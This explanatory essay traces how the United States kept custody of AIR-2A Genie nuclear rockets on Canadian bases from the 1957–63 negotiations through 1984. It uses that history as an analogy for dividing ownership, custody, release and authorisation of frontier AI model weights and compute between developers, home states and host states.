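# The Genie nuclear rocket in Canada and shared custody of frontier AI weights and compute

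## What was the Genie, and what does it mean to share custody of a weapon or a model?

The AIR-2A Genie was an unguided air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead. The Douglas Aircraft Company built it for the United States Air Force to break up formations of Soviet bombers. Canadian interceptors also carried it from 1965 to 1984, but Canada never owned the rockets. The United States kept them under its own guard on Canadian bases and would hand them over only under conditions set in a 1963 agreement between the two governments.

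Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises a similar problem. A company in one country trains a powerful system, other countries want to use it and perhaps keep it on their own soil, and the first country wants a say in what they do with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists "multiparty control" over risky training runs as one way governments might enforce rules on AI. How much the Canadian case can teach depends on exactly what the two countries shared and on the kind of object involved.

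### The rocket, the aircraft and the command

The Genie was large for an air-to-air weapon. Ray's *Nuclear Armament*, a history produced by the US Air Defense Command, describes it as nine and a half feet (2.9 metres) long and nearly a foot and a half wide, weighing over 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms). A solid-fuel motor drove it about six miles (ten kilometres) at around three times the speed of sound. The W25 warhead made up about 219 pounds of that weight. A timer inside the warhead set off ordinary high explosive, which squeezed plutonium to the point of detonation.

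The rocket had no guidance system. The aircraft's radar and fire-control system aimed and fired it, and it then flew until its timer ran out. Accuracy mattered little because the explosion was so big. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and Nuclear Weapons* gives a yield of 1.5 to 2 kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's, and a blast radius of 300 metres. Ray says the Genie would pulverise anything within a mile, which is hard to believe for a charge of that size.

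Canadian crews thought of the weapon as a bigger bang, and blast is a fair short description of its effect. In *Secrets of the BOMARC*, the historian Maloney (2014) argues that the physics was more complicated, because the warhead gave off a pulse of X-rays that superheated the surrounding air, as well as neutrons that might have spoiled the bomb inside the bomber. The claim about neutrons relies on a retired pilot's recollection, and Maloney treats that effect as a by-product.

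Air Defense Command credited the Genie with a kill probability of 92 per cent, based on 37 test shots without nuclear warheads, 34 of which it counted as probable hits. The figure therefore depends on how close the command assumed a rocket had to come to destroy its target. Only one Genie ever exploded with its nuclear warhead. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *McDonnell Douglas Air-2A Genie Rocket*, an American F-89J interceptor launched it at 18,000 feet over Nevada on 19 July 1957. *The Missing Essential Part* (Maloney, 2014) recounts that the entire leadership of the Royal Canadian Air Force (RCAF) watched.

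Several devices protected the Genie against accidents. The warhead could not arm itself until the rocket had left the aircraft and travelled a certain distance. In the cockpit, wire and seals held the arming and selector switches in their safe positions, and the aircraft's commander had to break the seals deliberately. But the switches would work for anyone who could reach them, whether or not either government wanted the rocket fired.

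Canada carried the Genie on the CF-101 Voodoo, an American-built, all-weather interceptor flown by a pilot and a navigator. The Air Force Museum of Alberta's *CF-101 Voodoo* page lists 66 aircraft, in service from 1961 to 1984, with a top speed of Mach 1.7. Each could carry two Genies and two conventional Falcon missiles, but for the first years they had only the Falcons. Crews stood alert at five minutes' notice and usually slept with their flight gear laid out beside them.

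In 1960 RCAF planners calculated that this force needed 312 rockets. They used an American formula of 2.6 sorties per aircraft, with two Genies per sortie, and applied it to 60 aircraft. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives a planned total of 330 and notes that historians still disagree about how many nuclear weapons Canada actually had on its soil.

The Voodoos served under the North American Air Defence Command (NORAD), a joint command of Canada and the United States based at Colorado Springs. NORAD (2013) dates its creation to September 1957 and its formal founding to 12 May 1958; "Air" became "Aerospace" in 1981. The joint command was meant to speed up the response to an attack. Previously, each country had its own air defence plan, and national commanders had to consult one another before carrying out the plans, which an attack by nuclear-armed bombers might not leave time to do.

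NORAD's founding agreement (Government of Canada, 1958) gave its commander "operational control", meaning "the power to direct, co-ordinate, and control the operational activities of forces" that the two countries assigned to the command. Each country remained responsible for its own forces' discipline, administration and unit training. The commander answered to the military chiefs of both countries. The commander and the deputy had to come from different countries, both governments had to approve both appointments, and the deputy took over whenever the commander was away. The two countries were to approve NORAD's wartime plans in peacetime so that they would not have to negotiate them during an attack.

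An officer of one country could therefore direct the other country's squadrons in battle. But none of the agreement's eleven principles covers handing over nuclear warheads. Canada could, and did, put its Voodoos under NORAD without receiving any Genies.

### Five things that "control" runs together

Time's *Canada Nuclear Impasse* reports a dispute over control of any American nuclear weapons in Canada. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker insisted on "joint control". Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, objected that American law forbade this. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the United States had to retain "custody" but was ready to negotiate "control". All three could have been right because they were talking about different things.

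"Custody" covers at least five different powers. The table lists each one and the party that held it once the Genies were in Canada.

| Part of control | What it means | Who had it for the Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Legal title to the item | The United States |
| Custody | Physical possession and guarding | US Air Force detachments at the Voodoo bases |
| Release | The custodian's act of handing the item over for use | The United States, on agreed conditions |
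| Authorisation | A government's decision that the item may be used | Both governments |
| Ability to operate | Aircraft, crews, training and technical knowledge | Canada, with American help |

The entry for authorisation follows the official account of August 1963. *Canada's H-Bombs* (1963), a report from Ottawa in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, states that both nations had to agree before anyone fired. It also quotes Pearson, by then prime minister, arguing that because custody stayed with the United States, the arrangement did not add to the number of governments with nuclear weapons "at their independent disposal". Pearson's argument depends on the five-part division. By his reasoning, Canada could have the aircraft, the crews and a vote on firing without being a nuclear power, provided that it lacked custody.

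Different bodies can hold these powers, even within one country. In early 1957 Air Defense Command had custody of Genies and the aircraft and crews to fire them, but for most purposes it did not have authorisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who stood above the command, forbade it to fly live Genies except at a raised state of alert. The command asked them to relax the rule but was refused, and it flew no live Genie on operations for more than five years, until it dispersed its aircraft during the Cuban missile crisis of late 1962.

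People most easily confuse release with authorisation. Release meant getting a weapon to the aircraft, while using it required separate authorisation, and an agreement had to provide for both. Under the 1962 plans, as Maloney describes them, NORAD's normal level of alert called for two nuclear-armed aircraft per squadron at fifteen minutes' notice. A rocket could therefore be loaded on an interceptor even though no government had decided that anyone should fire it.

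Canada's ability to operate the Genie depended partly on the United States, which could limit access to know-how as well as warheads. Buying Voodoos did not give Canada the knowledge to store, load and maintain a nuclear rocket. Maloney explains that the two countries needed a series of agreements for each type of weapon before training could begin and the air forces could share information. Until then, RCAF engineers had to design their bases partly by guesswork.

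Canada could also keep the weapons out from the start, because the bases were on its territory. This was true even at Goose Bay, Labrador, where the United States had everything in the table. An American squadron there received aircraft that could carry the Genie in July 1957, and the US Air Force went ahead and built a storage compound, but Canada did not give permission to store the rockets. The Americans planned instead to fly them in during an emergency. Inspectors who watched a trial in 1959 concluded that this would take at least six hours in ideal conditions, too long to meet the first bombers.

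### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, able to write computer code, analyse documents or carry out long tasks on instruction. It is a neural network, which in practice means a very large mathematical function, *y = f(x; w)*, where *x* is the input, such as a question, *y* is the output, and *w* is the weights, a long list of numbers. The designers choose the general form of *f*, but nobody writes the weights by hand.

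Training determines the weights. A computer feeds the network examples from an enormous dataset, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. Sastry and colleagues describe training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. The amount of computation depends on the number of weights, the amount of data, and how many times the computer runs through that data.

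Running a trained model doesn't change its weights. A user supplies a new *x*, and the computer uses the weights to calculate *y*. The same file can then be reused, and many copies can run at once, whereas a Genie could be used only once.

Both activities need compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Frontier training often takes thousands of these chips working together and a large supply of electricity. Sastry and colleagues distinguish sharply between chips and everything else that goes into AI. Chips are physical goods, so a supplier can refuse to deliver them and an inspector can count them. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person can use them without reducing the supply for others.

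To someone who wants to use an AI model, the weights and the compute are each of little use without the other, somewhat like the Genie and the Voodoo aircraft that carried it. But both parts of the Canadian weapon were hardware, while in an AI system only the compute is.

### The same questions for a model abroad

Suppose a company places the weights of its best model in a data centre in another country, whose ministries and firms want to use it. This arrangement has three parties: the developer, which trained the model and holds its weights; the home state, whose law governs the developer; and the host state, where the weights are now stored. The Genie involved only two parties, both governments, because the United States filled the first two roles. Its government owned and guarded the rockets and also made the law about them.

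A private developer now owns the model. A home state that wants the position the United States had in 1963 has to get it through legislation or a contract with the developer, which may have commercial reasons to want the model used more widely than the government does.

Custody is harder to assign. The disks are in the host state, and guards and technicians from a data-centre operator, possibly a fourth party, may look after them, but only the developer knows the passwords. The developer will also have kept copies in its own country, so whoever guards the building abroad has custody of only one copy, which is much weaker than custody of the model.

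A developer can release a model to a host state by letting users there send questions and receive answers while it keeps the weights, or by handing over the weights. The first form has a rough precedent in air defence. Before Canada had any nuclear rockets, Maloney notes, an agreement allowed American interceptors carrying Genies into Canadian airspace once an air defence warning was in force. Canada got the protection without handling the weapon, but it had no say over how many aircraft came or what they shot at. A country that only rents access to a model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

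Each of the three parties may claim the right of authorisation. The home state can forbid the export or attach conditions, the host state can regulate what happens on its own territory, and the developer can set terms of service. They do not have to agree unless they have signed something that requires it.

Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. In this example, the chips are already in the host state, in the same building as the weights. Canada similarly had Voodoos and Genies on the same airfields, and an American detachment kept them apart with a fence and a key. That was enough because each Genie was a physical object that could be in only one place at a time. Each warhead had its own number. On American bases, each Genie was stored in its own concrete bay, and moving one required a purpose-built trailer. A rocket stored at Comox in British Columbia could not also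 be somewhere else, so when the last Genies went back to the United States in 1984, Canada had none.

Weights have none of these properties. A guard who checks that a file is still on its disk learns nothing about whether someone copied it last week. But much of what Canada and the United States agreed had nothing to do with bays and trailers. Requiring a commander and deputy to come from different countries and approving plans before a crisis would work as well for a body that supervises a data centre. Which parts of the Genie arrangement depended on the rocket being a single physical object?

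## How did Canada come to fly a nuclear rocket it did not own?

Canada and the United States made their first agreement about the Genie in 1957, and the first rockets reached Canadian bases in 1965. Between those dates, a dispute over nuclear weapons brought down a Canadian government. Shortly before it fell, officials from both countries spent several weeks looking for a part of the weapon that could stay in the United States, so that the rockets in Canada would not work until the part was added.

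### American rockets in Canadian airspace

The first agreement covered only American aircraft. Soviet bombers would have to cross Canada to reach the cities and air bases of the northern United States, and American commanders wanted to meet them as far north as possible. Under the February 1957 terms, which Maloney quotes, American Genies could enter Canadian airspace only during a yellow or red air defence warning. The interceptors were to stay mainly over the territory bordering the Great Lakes, up to about 50 degrees north (roughly the latitude of Winnipeg), and could use Canadian bases there.

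Both air forces regarded this as a stopgap. The RCAF planned to arm its next interceptor, the Canadian-designed CF-105 Arrow, with Genies, and in 1958 it studied a requirement for 560 to 1,000 of the rockets.

The terms soon became looser. According to NORAD's history of the second half of 1959, the northern limit had already moved to 54 degrees when a new one-year agreement, in effect from 30 June 1959, removed it. The agreement also dropped the coloured warnings, and American interceptors could now bring Genies into Canada whenever NORAD's commander declared "Air Defense Readiness". A few months later, NORAD matched that level to DEFCON 1, the highest of the five American alert levels. NORAD did not learn of the new terms until August.

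Diefenbaker was prime minister when Canada accepted these terms. His government later refused to take warheads, but under the terms a war could still have led to nuclear explosions over Canada, with Americans rather than Canadians flying the aircraft that caused them.

### Voodoos without warheads

In February 1959, the month he cancelled the Arrow, Diefenbaker told the House of Commons that Canada's new defensive weapons would reach their full potential only with nuclear warheads, and that his government was discussing with Washington how to get them. According to a draft of the statement published by the Diefenbaker Canada Centre, Canada wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons "at the independent disposal of national governments", so ownership and custody of the warheads should stay with the United States.

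A first legal step followed in May. The New Zealand Press Association's *Canada and America* reported an agreement under which the two countries would exchange atomic information for defence and train military staff to use atomic weapons. The warheads themselves needed a second agreement, and Diefenbaker never signed one.

One reason was Howard Green, who became foreign minister in June 1959. Green was campaigning for disarmament at the United Nations and thought Canada could not do this while accepting nuclear weapons at home. His deputy, Norman Robertson, agreed, as did George Ignatieff, who became Diefenbaker's adviser on nuclear questions in 1961. Douglas Harkness, the defence minister from 1960, wanted the warheads, and so did the chiefs of staff and Robert Bryce, the secretary to the cabinet. In January 1961 Bryce wrote to Diefenbaker on the assumption that the prime minister had decided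 to accept them, and said that "the chief difficulty is, of course, Mr. Green."

*New Ways of Thinking about Nuclear Weapons and Canada's Defence Policy* (Simpson 1998) explains that the two camps had different fears. Harkness's side feared abandonment, meaning that Canada's allies might retaliate or stop counting on it if it broke its promises. Green's side feared entrapment, meaning that the United States would pull Canada into a war that Canada had not chosen. Putting a nuclear rocket on a Canadian aircraft would ease the fear of abandonment but increase the fear of entrapment.

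In December 1960 Cabinet agreed on a policy that both camps could accept. Canada would prepare the aircraft, missiles, bases and training so that its forces would be ready for American warheads "if and when" it considered them necessary. On that basis, Canada agreed in March 1961 to acquire the Voodoos. It was already committed to the Bomarc, a long-range, ground-launched anti-aircraft missile, for one squadron at North Bay, Ontario, and another at La Macaza, Quebec. The Voodoo could still fight with its conventional Falcon missiles, but the Bomarc could carry only a nuclear warhead.

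Voodoos began to arrive in the second half of 1961, during the confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin. The storage sites for their rockets had a Category C priority for funds, below the drainage of married quarters at Moose Jaw, and the chief of the air staff, Hugh Campbell, had to intervene. Campbell had already told Harkness that a Voodoo without nuclear weapons was a waste of a very expensive interceptor. The Americans were also losing patience. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Canada to the Department of State*, Livingston Merchant, the American ambassador in Ottawa, called Canada's failure to face the warhead question the "greatest single outstanding problem" between the two countries.

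### The Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba, and American forces went to DEFCON 3. Harkness asked Diefenbaker to put Canadian forces on a matching alert. According to Featherstone (2019), in *Civil-Military Relations*, Diefenbaker refused, Harkness told the service chiefs to prepare quietly, and Diefenbaker gave way on 24 October. By then some American forces had moved up to DEFCON 2.

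Simpson attributes the delay to fear of entrapment. Diefenbaker thought an alert might itself set off a war. He told cabinet that a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, supported this view, although Macmillan backed Kennedy throughout.

Also on 24 October, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked Ottawa to let the command bring nuclear weapons into Canada and start arming Canadian forces with them. Frank Miller, the chairman of the chiefs of staff, took the request to Diefenbaker, Green and Harkness. According to a report of the meeting, they "bowed away from the question of nuclear tips".

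Slemon then reported that the Voodoos could be armed fastest by flying south to load Genies at American bases. Loading them in Canada would take a great deal of work, mainly because nobody had trained the technicians. Half a squadron of Bomarcs could be ready six days after an order, and the whole squadron after nine. The Soviet Union announced six days after Kennedy's broadcast that it would remove the missiles from Cuba. If Ottawa had given the order on the night of the broadcast, about fourteen Bomarcs would have been ready as the crisis ended.

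Maloney also claims that American transports did fly some Bomarc warheads to North Bay during the crisis, and that crews mounted them on the missiles. If so, nuclear weapons entered Canada with no agreement to cover them. But his source is one Canadian general, and the claim is hard to reconcile with Slemon's estimate. No Genies came, though the Voodoo bases marked out temporary storage areas for them.

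### The "missing essential part"

The crisis shook the ministers, and on 30 October cabinet agreed to reopen talks with Washington in strict secrecy. Cabinet wanted the warheads for the forces in Canada, or essential parts of those warheads, to stay in the United States until an emergency. Crews would then fit them to the Canadian weapons within minutes or hours.

The RCAF's leaders had already argued against storing warheads in the United States. In February 1962 Campbell advised that the Bomarc sites would take ninety days to get ready under that arrangement, and that in an emergency the US Air Force would need its few trained warhead technicians for itself. Maloney finds no sign that the RCAF asked the Americans first, and he notes that Campbell counted only two of the three available transport squadrons. He thinks Campbell and Miller did not want to offer the politicians an easy but risky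 way out.

Talks began in Ottawa on 21 November. Ivan White, the American chargé d'affaires, led the US side and recorded the talks in *Preliminary Negotiations with the Canadian Government on Possible Nuclear Support* (White, 1962). His account suggests that they were improvised. Neither of the two Canadian negotiators had a copy of the cabinet's instructions, and one had received them only by word of mouth. They said their ministers were "groping" for a device that would provide a real defence and still leave Canada "formally non-nuclearized", because that status might be useful in disarmament talks.

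One option was to keep complete warheads on transport aircraft in the United States, always ready to leave, but this would have cost too much and taken too long. Another was to send the Voodoos to American bases when the alert level rose. The Canadian negotiators themselves pointed out that the aircraft would be too far south and need more fuel, that nobody had worked out how they would reload after a first sortie, and that the plan did not cover the Bomarcs. NORAD's staff had objected earlier that month that it would take fighters from an already thin defence and crowd them together just when they should scatter. The ministers also worried that the public would notice, and suggested frequent training flights to the south so that such movements would seem routine.

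The remaining option was the "missing part" plan, under which the United States would store its warheads at the Canadian bases with one critical component removed from each. When NORAD reached a specified level of alert, aircraft would bring the components north and technicians would fit them. Stevenson's *Nuclear Secrets and Interpretations of the Diefenbaker Government's Demise, 1962-63*, which draws on documents published in 2013, shows that negotiators settled on an arming plug for the Bomarc's warhead at a second round of talks on 4 and 5 December. The plug would make the missiles operational in less than three hours. For the Genie they had two candidates, an umbilical power cable and an ejector rack, with arming times of between one and four hours.

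Judging by their names, the cable and the rack helped connect the rocket to the aircraft. A Genie without them would still have contained a complete nuclear warhead, so Canada's claim to be free of nuclear weapons would have depended on where those parts were kept.

The plan also had to be carried out before bombers could arrive. Harkness wrote that Canada could count on two to three hours' warning of an attack, so delivery and installation could take no more than two. Stevenson warns that historians have relied too heavily on Harkness, who wrote his side of the quarrel during an Atlantic crossing in August 1963. But a NORAD exercise gives some independent support to his estimate of the warning time. In a mock attack staged for Kennedy in June 1963, the bombers were due two and a half hours after they crossed the northern radar line. Arming the Genie would have met Harkness's two-hour limit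 at best and exceeded it by two hours at worst.

Those figures left out the time governments needed. Campbell's successor, Larry Dunlap, briefed officials in November on how long it would take to deliver whole warheads. He allowed an hour for Canada's request and the resulting American orders, plus however long ministers took to decide, which he said the officials could judge better than he could. Tying the flights to a NORAD alert level would have saved some of this time. But the alert level would still have had to be raised, and in October Diefenbaker had taken two days to agree to that.

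Canada could have sent for the parts early, while a crisis was still building, but a paper on the lessons of Cuba by the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the cabinet, explained why a government would hesitate to do so. If Canada asked for nuclear weapons, people at home and abroad would conclude that it had good reason, perhaps secret, to think war was coming. That could cause alarm and make the crisis worse. Ministers would still have to ask early, when asking was most likely to do harm and war might yet be avoided, because the parts would arrive too late if they waited until they were sure. Keeping complete warheads on the base avoided this choice because they were delivered in peacetime.

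The Canadian negotiators thought they had the makings of an agreement, but senior officials in Washington rejected it as "contrived". Willis Armstrong of the State Department later explained to Canadian diplomats that the scheme might do nothing for continental defence, could add to the confusion of a growing emergency, and would mislead the public about the state of the air defences. He also said that four years of talks had failed, and "not really for technical reasons".

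### An election and an exchange of notes

In January 1963 Pearson committed the Liberal Party to accepting the warheads, a sharp change from his earlier views. In 1960 he had said that if Canadian forces were to have such weapons, Canada should own them and have sole authority over their use. Later that year he had argued for getting out of nuclear armament completely. He now argued that Canada had made a promise and should keep it.

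Diefenbaker replied in the Commons on 25 January and revealed the secret talks. According to The Press' *Canada May Reject Warheads* (1963), he said that the Voodoo already had a conventional role and suggested that Canada might do better to write off the other weapons that needed nuclear warheads. The Voodoos and Bomarcs together had cost 235 million dollars. Time reported that he also claimed Canadian forces could get nuclear weapons immediately in a war. Three months earlier, Slemon had put the time at six days for half a squadron.

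The State Department publicly contradicted Diefenbaker on 30 January. In a statement quoted in *N. American Defence Row*, it said that warheads for Canada would not enlarge the "nuclear club", because the United States would keep custody of them, and that the two countries could work out joint control over their use. Washington had a political motive as well as a concern for the facts. Stevenson cites a 21 January memorandum in which an adviser, Lawrence Legere, urged Kennedy to make no concessions, partly because firmness could add to Diefenbaker's difficulties as an election approached. Harkness resigned, the government lost a vote of confidence on 5 February, and Pearson won the April election without a majority.

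Pearson met Kennedy at Hyannis Port, Massachusetts, in May. American officials there told reporters that the two sides could probably finish negotiating by early June, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Warheads For Canada*. The negotiations lasted until 16 August.

The agreement was an exchange of notes, in which one government sets out terms in a letter, the other accepts them in its reply, and the two letters together are binding. *Exchange of Notes Constituting Agreement Concerning the Provision of Nuclear Warheads* consists of letters between Martin, Canada's foreign minister, and Walton Butterworth, the American ambassador. The United States kept custody of the warheads, and firing them required both governments' consent. At the Ottawa talks, the Americans had described such an agreement as an umbrella. The governments would set the principles, and their armed services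 would work out the technical details for each weapon.

Pearson expected a direct telephone line to Kennedy to follow. He was relaxed about leaving the agreement, telling The Press that if Canada ever wanted to repudiate it, "we would write another Note".

His main defence was that American custody created no new independent nuclear power. Diefenbaker's draft of February 1959 already contained this principle, and the State Department had made the argument in January. It is sound as far as it goes, since Canada could not start a nuclear war alone with weapons it could not get at. But Green also worried that other countries, in the Middle East for instance, would follow Canada's example and want nuclear weapons. American custody does little to prevent that, and may even make the example easier to follow by giving the next country a respectable way to ask for weapons.

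### Was the delay a mistake?

Maloney concludes, "In seeking to retain sovereignty, the Diefenbaker government compromised it." He argues that Canada, without nuclear weapons of its own to fire, effectively left its air defence to the United States. He adds that holding such a debate during the most dangerous crisis of the period casts serious doubt on the government's competence.

Simpson thinks the critics in Diefenbaker's government knew better what they were doing. Diefenbaker believed he would be partly responsible if nuclear weapons were ever used, and he wanted joint control partly to restrain the Americans. Others around him wanted time. Ignatieff later admitted that the demand for joint control was "no more than a holding action", which the Americans would never accept and which left Green free to pursue arms control. Simpson also interprets the missing-part proposal as a way to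 put off a decision.

The evidence for that last step is weaker. Ignatieff's admission concerned joint control, and the records Stevenson uses show that Canadian officials timed the delivery of plugs and cables and believed they could reach a deal. Stevenson concludes that the newly opened files at least partly rehabilitate Diefenbaker. Simpson concedes that Diefenbaker probably never thought through the military consequences of either idea.

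Ignatieff also seems to have been wrong about what the Americans would accept. In July 1960 Diefenbaker had told the Commons that joint control meant any use would need both the president's authorisation, which American law required, and Canada's own decision, which Canada would insist on. Pearson obtained much the same terms in 1963. Diefenbaker at times asked for more, including joint custody, but he could very likely have had Pearson's terms two years earlier, and the delay did not get Canada a better agreement.

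Canada did get several years without American warheads at its bases, if Maloney's story about North Bay is mistaken. Green valued that in itself. But Maloney is more convincing on sovereignty. The delay did little to protect it, because under the 1959 terms American aircraft would have carried Genies into Canadian airspace in a war anyway.

### From the notes to the last rocket

The notes did not immediately bring any rockets to Canadian bases. In January 1963 the RCAF had estimated that, after an agreement, the Bomarcs would need nineteen weeks to become operational with nuclear weapons and the Voodoos twelve to eighteen months, largely because of the building work. The estimate proved accurate. In late November, when a member of parliament asked the defence minister whether there were nuclear weapons on Canadian soil, the minister replied, "Not that I am aware of," according to *Canada's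 Bomarc Missiles*. The first Bomarc warheads arrived on the night of 3 January 1964, twenty weeks after the notes.

Canada's Voodoos still had no Genies, and the air forces covered the gap themselves. Under the standing plan, eighteen American Voodoos would move to Chatham, Bagotville and North Bay when NORAD declared DEFCON 1. In February 1964 an American general and a Canadian air marshal added a "hip pocket plan", which they agreed not to put in writing. In "a real flap", aircraft would fly north loaded and south unloaded, and if there was time, fighters would ferry more rockets to the Canadian bases, as far as the handling equipment there allowed. Maloney found the plan in an officer's diary.

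This arrangement resembled the plan Diefenbaker's ministers had favoured, to fly nuclear weapons north at the last minute, which experts had told them would not work. The officers accepted it as a stopgap for a year or so, whereas the ministers had wanted a permanent policy. But the two officers had privately settled how nuclear weapons might enter Canada, six months after their governments had signed a formal agreement on the subject.

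American transports brought the first Genies to the Voodoo bases in 1965, and American custodial detachments took charge of them. The rockets arrived almost too late to be useful. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, NORAD had expected missiles to become the main threat sometime after 1965, and the Genie was no use against missiles. Bryce had told Diefenbaker in 1961 that Canada would need defensive nuclear weapons for about five years and could then leave them to the United States.

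Canada kept the Genie for nineteen years. In January 1969 it ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to accept them, or control over them, from anyone. Canada could honour that promise and keep the rockets only if American custody meant that no transfer had taken place. This was the legal form of the argument Pearson had made in 1963. The Bomarc warheads left La Macaza in the spring of 1972. The Genies stayed until the Voodoo retired in 1984, and its replacement, the CF-18, carried only conventional weapons.

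## Who physically held the rockets, and was it a two-key system?

American airmen had custody of every Genie in Canada from its arrival until it left the country or a Canadian crew took off to fire it, but they had no aircraft that could fire one. The Genie had no pair of keys for two officers to turn, although people often call this kind of arrangement "dual-key". Control depended on who stood where on the airfield, and it worked better at some moments than at others.

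### From the transport aircraft to the locker

The rockets came north in C-124 Globemasters, which were four-engined propeller transports. Maloney describes three squadrons of fifteen C-124s each that specialised in nuclear weapons, with crews trained to guard the cargo and stow it safely. In 1962 the US Air Force gave them the bland name "Logistics Support Squadrons" and put them in an ordinary transport wing, where they would not stand out among some 400 other C-124s.

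At the Voodoo bases, the transport crews handed the rockets to other Americans. According to The NBC Group's *425th MUNS (USAF)*, the 425th Munitions Maintenance Squadron existed to provide "Custodial and Maintenance functions for US material in Canada". Its headquarters were in New York State at first, but most of its people lived on Canadian bases in six custodial detachments, each working with a particular Canadian unit.

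| Detachment | Base | Canadian unit | Weapon | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North Bay, Ontario | 446 Squadron | Bomarc | 1972 |
| 2 | La Macaza, Quebec | 447 Squadron | Bomarc | 1972 |
| 3 | Bagotville, Quebec | 425 Squadron | Genie | 1984 |
| 4 | Chatham, New Brunswick | 416 Squadron | Genie | 1976 |
| 5 | Comox, British Columbia | 409 Squadron | Genie | 1984 |
| 6 | Val d'Or, Quebec | Part of 425 Squadron | Genie | 1976 |

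For the last eight years, only Bagotville and Comox had detachments to look after Genies. The squadron made a point of finding bilingual Americans for Bagotville.

The Genies became operational in June 1965. The NB Aviation Museum in New Brunswick attributes the long wait after the 1963 notes to strict training requirements, but training was probably only part of the reason, because the RCAF had expected construction to take most of that time.

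Each storage site had two earth-covered buildings with two rows of seven lockers each, for a total of 28 lockers, or enough rockets for 14 Voodoos at two apiece. Maloney bases this count on his own survey of the remains at Chatham. He names four bases with such sites but then refers to three, so the total for Canada is uncertain.

In 1960 the RCAF wanted 312 rockets, or about 62 for each of the five squadrons it then expected to have. A 28-locker site held less than half that number, enough for every Voodoo in the squadron to take off fully loaded once. After that, the squadron would need more rockets from somewhere else. Ray gives an American Voodoo squadron's allotment as 148.

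Canada also built Genie storage that no detachment ever used for Genies. The RCAF had obtained American drawings of a standard storage building, but learned in 1962 that the Americans now considered the design obsolete and possibly unsafe. The replacement design was still secret, and Canada had no right to see it without an agreement. RCAF engineers therefore designed their own magazines for Uplands, near Ottawa, and North Bay, but the rockets eventually went to other bases.

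Custody included maintaining the rockets as well as guarding them. In American squadrons, technicians tested the pressure of each warhead every 30 days and checked the rest of the rocket every 60. The rockets also had to be kept warm, because tests in 1961 showed that the motor was unreliable below 0°F (−18°C), and January nights at Bagotville are often colder than that. The Voodoo had no circuit to power the rocket's heating blanket. Ground crews ran electricity into the storage bays and wheeled portable heaters out to the alert aircraft to blow hot air into their weapons bays. In Canada, as Maloney notes, American custodians had to do the warhead maintenance, so a Canadian squadron relied on them for a working rocket as well as for access to it.

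### Loading and alert

Ray describes how American squadrons loaded the rockets on the same type of aircraft. The crew rolled each Genie under the Voodoo on a four-wheeled trailer and raised it with the trailer's hydraulic lift. They crouched because the weapons bay was only about waist-high, and they painted guidelines on the aircraft to help them line up the trailer. Three lugs attached each rocket to a rack on a rotating door in the aircraft's belly. Once both rockets were in place, the door turned over to carry them inside, and it turned again just before firing.

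A pin in the igniter kept the rocket motor from starting during this process. The precautions were warranted. At Ellsworth Air Force Base in May 1959, explosive bolts on an older interceptor accidentally fired and released a live Genie. The trailer still underneath kept it from falling to the ground.

Canadian squadrons kept two Voodoos, armed only with conventional missiles, at five minutes' notice to identify unknown aircraft. The number of aircraft with Genies depended on the alert level. At Alpha, the normal level, two aircraft stood ready at fifteen minutes' notice. Bravo raised the number of aircraft to six, and Charlie put every combat-ready aircraft on five minutes' notice.

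At two rockets per aircraft, four Genies were out of their lockers under Alpha and twelve under Bravo, and under Charlie all of them could be. American custody was therefore most secure in quiet times, when up to 24 of a base's 28 rockets were in American-controlled storage. In a grave crisis, all 28 might be loaded in Canadian aircraft, with Canadian crews a few steps away.

### Inspections

An American squadron had to show that it could handle nuclear weapons before it received any. Inspectors came at least 30 days before the first delivery, again within 90 days after it, and then at least once every eighteen months. They could also come unannounced. They checked the alarms, the storage, the training records and the "two-man" rule, under which nobody could be alone with a warhead, and they watched crews test and load weapons. A squadron that failed lost its combat-ready status until it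 passed.

Some squadrons failed inspections. In July 1960 inspectors at Dover, Delaware, found that the 98th Fighter-Interceptor Squadron had loaded a rocket without its motor safety pin, and that the supervisors were neither properly qualified nor using the required checklists. In August a second team found two Voodoos on alert with live Genies aboard and without the proper wire and seals on their armament selector switches. Those seals were among the few safeguards in the cockpit against a crew member launching a rocket. The division then reorganised the squadron and began checking all its fighter squadrons every quarter.

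The US Air Force also inspected Canadian units. The Bomarc site at La Macaza passed its inspection in November 1962, more than a year before the first warheads arrived under the 1963 agreement. Ray's timetable comes from American squadrons, and the Canadian one may have differed in its details. But the inspections gave the United States another way to withhold the weapons, because a Canadian squadron had to meet an American technical standard even if both governments wanted it armed.

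### The point at which custody passed

The RCAF Museum says that the United States would release the rockets to Canada only "for actual use". Standing alert did not count as use, so a Genie inside a parked Voodoo was still in American custody, even though the aircraft and the base were Canadian. Custody passed to Canada when the Americans released the loaded aircraft to take off on a real mission.

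That is the most natural reading, but it leaves some doubt about exactly when release took effect. It might have been when an American officer accepted the order, when the guard stepped aside, or when the aircraft began to roll. The histories by Maloney and the museums do not give a precise rule, which would belong in the air forces' own paperwork, such as Canada Declassified's *RCAF/USAF Supplementary Arrangement for CF-101/AIR-2A*.

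A parallel inside the United States supports the idea that custody could continue after the rockets were loaded onto aircraft. Air National Guard squadrons, part-time units that belong to the individual states, began standing alert with Genies in late 1962. American law required the rockets to stay in federal custody, so the Guard pilots who might have to fire them did not have custody of them. To maintain federal custody, the Air Force set rules for storage, maintenance, loading and guarding, and put its own technicians in charge of the weapons. It let Guard technicians help watch the loaded aircraft because it was short of people.

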